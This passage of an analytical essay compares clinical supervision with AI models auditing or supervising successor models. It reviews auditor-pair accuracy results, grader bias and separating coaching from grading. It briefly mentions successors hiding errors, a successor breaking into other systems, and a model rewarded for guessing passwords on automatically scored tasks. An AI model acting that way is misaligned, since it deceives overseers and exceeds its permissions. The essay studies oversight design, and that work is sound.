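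Wang and colleagues' results show why a developer has to test the particular pair of models. In their main experiment, the first model was always a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen. The table gives the percentage of right answers for three of the five auditors:

| Misleading cue | Qwen alone | Kimi alone | Qwen, then Kimi | Qwen, then GPT-4o | Qwen, then GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion | 83.0 | 87.5 | 40.0 | 88.7 | 57.5 |
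| Expert's recommendation | 66.5 | 82.0 | 50.0 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| Irrelevant remark | 95.5 | 97.0 | 80.5 | 94.0 | 93.0 |
| User's own opinion | 65.5 | 88.0 | 71.5 | 64.0 | 89.0 |

Kimi resisted the cues very well on its own but performed poorly as an auditor. If it had accepted every answer Qwen gave to the majority-opinion questions, it would have scored 83%. It scored 40%, so it must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one on at least 43% of the questions. Wang and colleagues don't explain why, and a technical fault, such as the program misreading Kimi's final answers, could have contributed. Across the five auditors and four cues, adding an auditor lowered accuracy in 13 of 20 combinations.

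The study starts from the idea that an auditor from a different family will spot more errors, but it doesn't test this properly. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model never had an auditor from its own family. In the only same-family pair, that model audited a much smaller Qwen, so both the audited model and the auditor differed from those in the other pairs. By the researchers' measure of how differently models behave, GPT-4o was about as similar to Qwen as a model from the same family would be, and it was the best auditor for three of the four cues. Kimi was the most different from all the other models.

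They also tried choosing an auditor automatically for each kind of cue. A rule based only on how different the auditor was and how well it resisted the cue by itself picked Kimi every time, and accuracy fell from 80.5% without an auditor to 66.0%. When the rule also included how well each pair had done on a separate set of questions, it picked GLM-5 for questions with the user's opinion and GPT-4o for the rest, and accuracy rose to 88.4%. This assumes that the developer knows which kind of cue a question contains. On questions with the user's opinion, GLM-5 did almost as well alone (88.5%) as when auditing Qwen, so replacing Qwen with GLM-5 on those questions would have worked about equally well.

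A second supervisor can therefore help, but the clinical habit of asking any competent outsider doesn't transfer to models. A developer should test candidates for the second model on questions with known answers, and choose the one with the highest score when the right answers it changes to wrong ones are subtracted from the first model's errors it corrects.

### Overseeing the supervisor and separating its jobs

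Supervisors can have supervision too, for example by showing a colleague a recording of themselves at work. Clinicians often recommend this, but it is one of the least tested measures. In *Reflective dialogue in clinical supervision* (Hill, Crowe and Gonsalvez, 2015), seven therapists and their supervisors watched a video of their latest supervision session, wrote down their reflections and then discussed them. They talked more openly about the therapists' anxiety, and some felt the alliance had improved. Several also noticed parallel process, but the exercise had asked them to compare the supervision with the therapy, so this is weak evidence that it occurred. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether anyone supervised better afterwards.

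A related proposal is to have one person coach the trainee and another decide whether the trainee passes, so that trainees have less reason to hide mistakes from the coach. But being scored doesn't always harm the relationship. In the Swedish study, supervision based on observers' scores did not measurably upset the staff or damage their alliance with the supervisor, though a low score in a research project is much less frightening than a failed placement.

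That study illustrates another reason to separate the jobs. The raters also supervised some of the staff and knew whose recordings they were rating. They could easily have seen progress in their own trainees that a stranger would not. Beckman and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the ratings.

Supervisors can also get more information without separating the jobs. Hill and colleagues note that in Ladany's 1996 survey, trainees most often withheld things by not mentioning them unless the supervisor brought them up. A direct question might therefore be enough to get an answer. Asking a successor "Did you find a solution in the files?" would probably reveal more than asking "Is there anything to report?"

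Separating coaching from grading makes sense for models too, mainly because training on a grader's scores makes those scores less trustworthy. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error specific to the grader, and that across answers quality has a variance of 3 and the error a variance of 1. If the two are unrelated, answers that score four points above average are on average only

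4 × 3 / (3 + 1) = 3

points better. The remaining point is the grader's error. A grader with independent errors would put the improvement at three points, while the original grader would put it at four. A second copy of the original grader would also say four, even if the developer called one copy the coach and the other the examiner. The separation therefore helps only if the examiner is a model with different errors or, better, a set of checked results.

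Successors could also become more open if their admissions went only to a coach and never lowered their scores, because they would no longer benefit from hiding errors. But some admissions should have consequences. A clinical supervisor who learns that a trainee is endangering clients has to act on it, and a developer who learns that a successor has been breaking into other systems can't ignore it in the release decision. A reasonable compromise would be to keep admissions out of the training score but let people see them before release.

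### Can models supervise each other without people?

Each supervisor could have its own supervisor, but the chain has to end somewhere. A psychoanalytic objection to leaving every decision to models is that they can then only improve the scores they give each other, and nothing connects those scores to whether the client feels better. On this view, such an arrangement provides quality control but not supervision, which requires a person who reads the reports and decides what should change.

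Some results are easy to check without a person, so this claim is wrong in general. If a successor writes a program to sort a million records and the supervisor model praises it, running the program will show whether the records are in order. That test gives the loop a check from the outside world, even if nobody reads the code. Yue and Vance's students learned almost as much from their own majority vote as from an answer key, although setting the threshold for the vote required some known answers.

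But an automatic check gives the loop feedback only on what it measures. The tasks that rewarded Mythos 5.1 for guessing passwords were scored automatically, and people had to notice the problem and remove the tasks.

The objection is much stronger for personal conversations. Suppose a user asks a model whether to leave their partner. Over thousands of rounds, two models could both rate a warm, balanced answer as best without either receiving any information about what happened to the people who got one.

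In *LLM-as-a-Supervisor*, Xu, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give feedback to human therapists. They argue that there is no gold standard for what a therapist should do, but that many common mistakes are easy to identify. A supervisor model could likewise check a successor's conversations for known mistakes, such as ignoring a mention of suicide. This would catch some bad answers, but it can't show that the other answers helped.

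Adding a person doesn't solve this problem by itself. Somebody who reads only the supervisor model's reports knows no more about the user than the model does, and the human supervisors whom Martino and colleagues studied also rated therapists too generously. The missing information has to come from users. A company could ask a random sample of users, some weeks after a conversation, whether it had helped, and keep their answers out of training so that the successor can't learn from them how to get good survey answers. People would still have to decide what counts as help, because a user who feels better after a conversation may have received bad advice.
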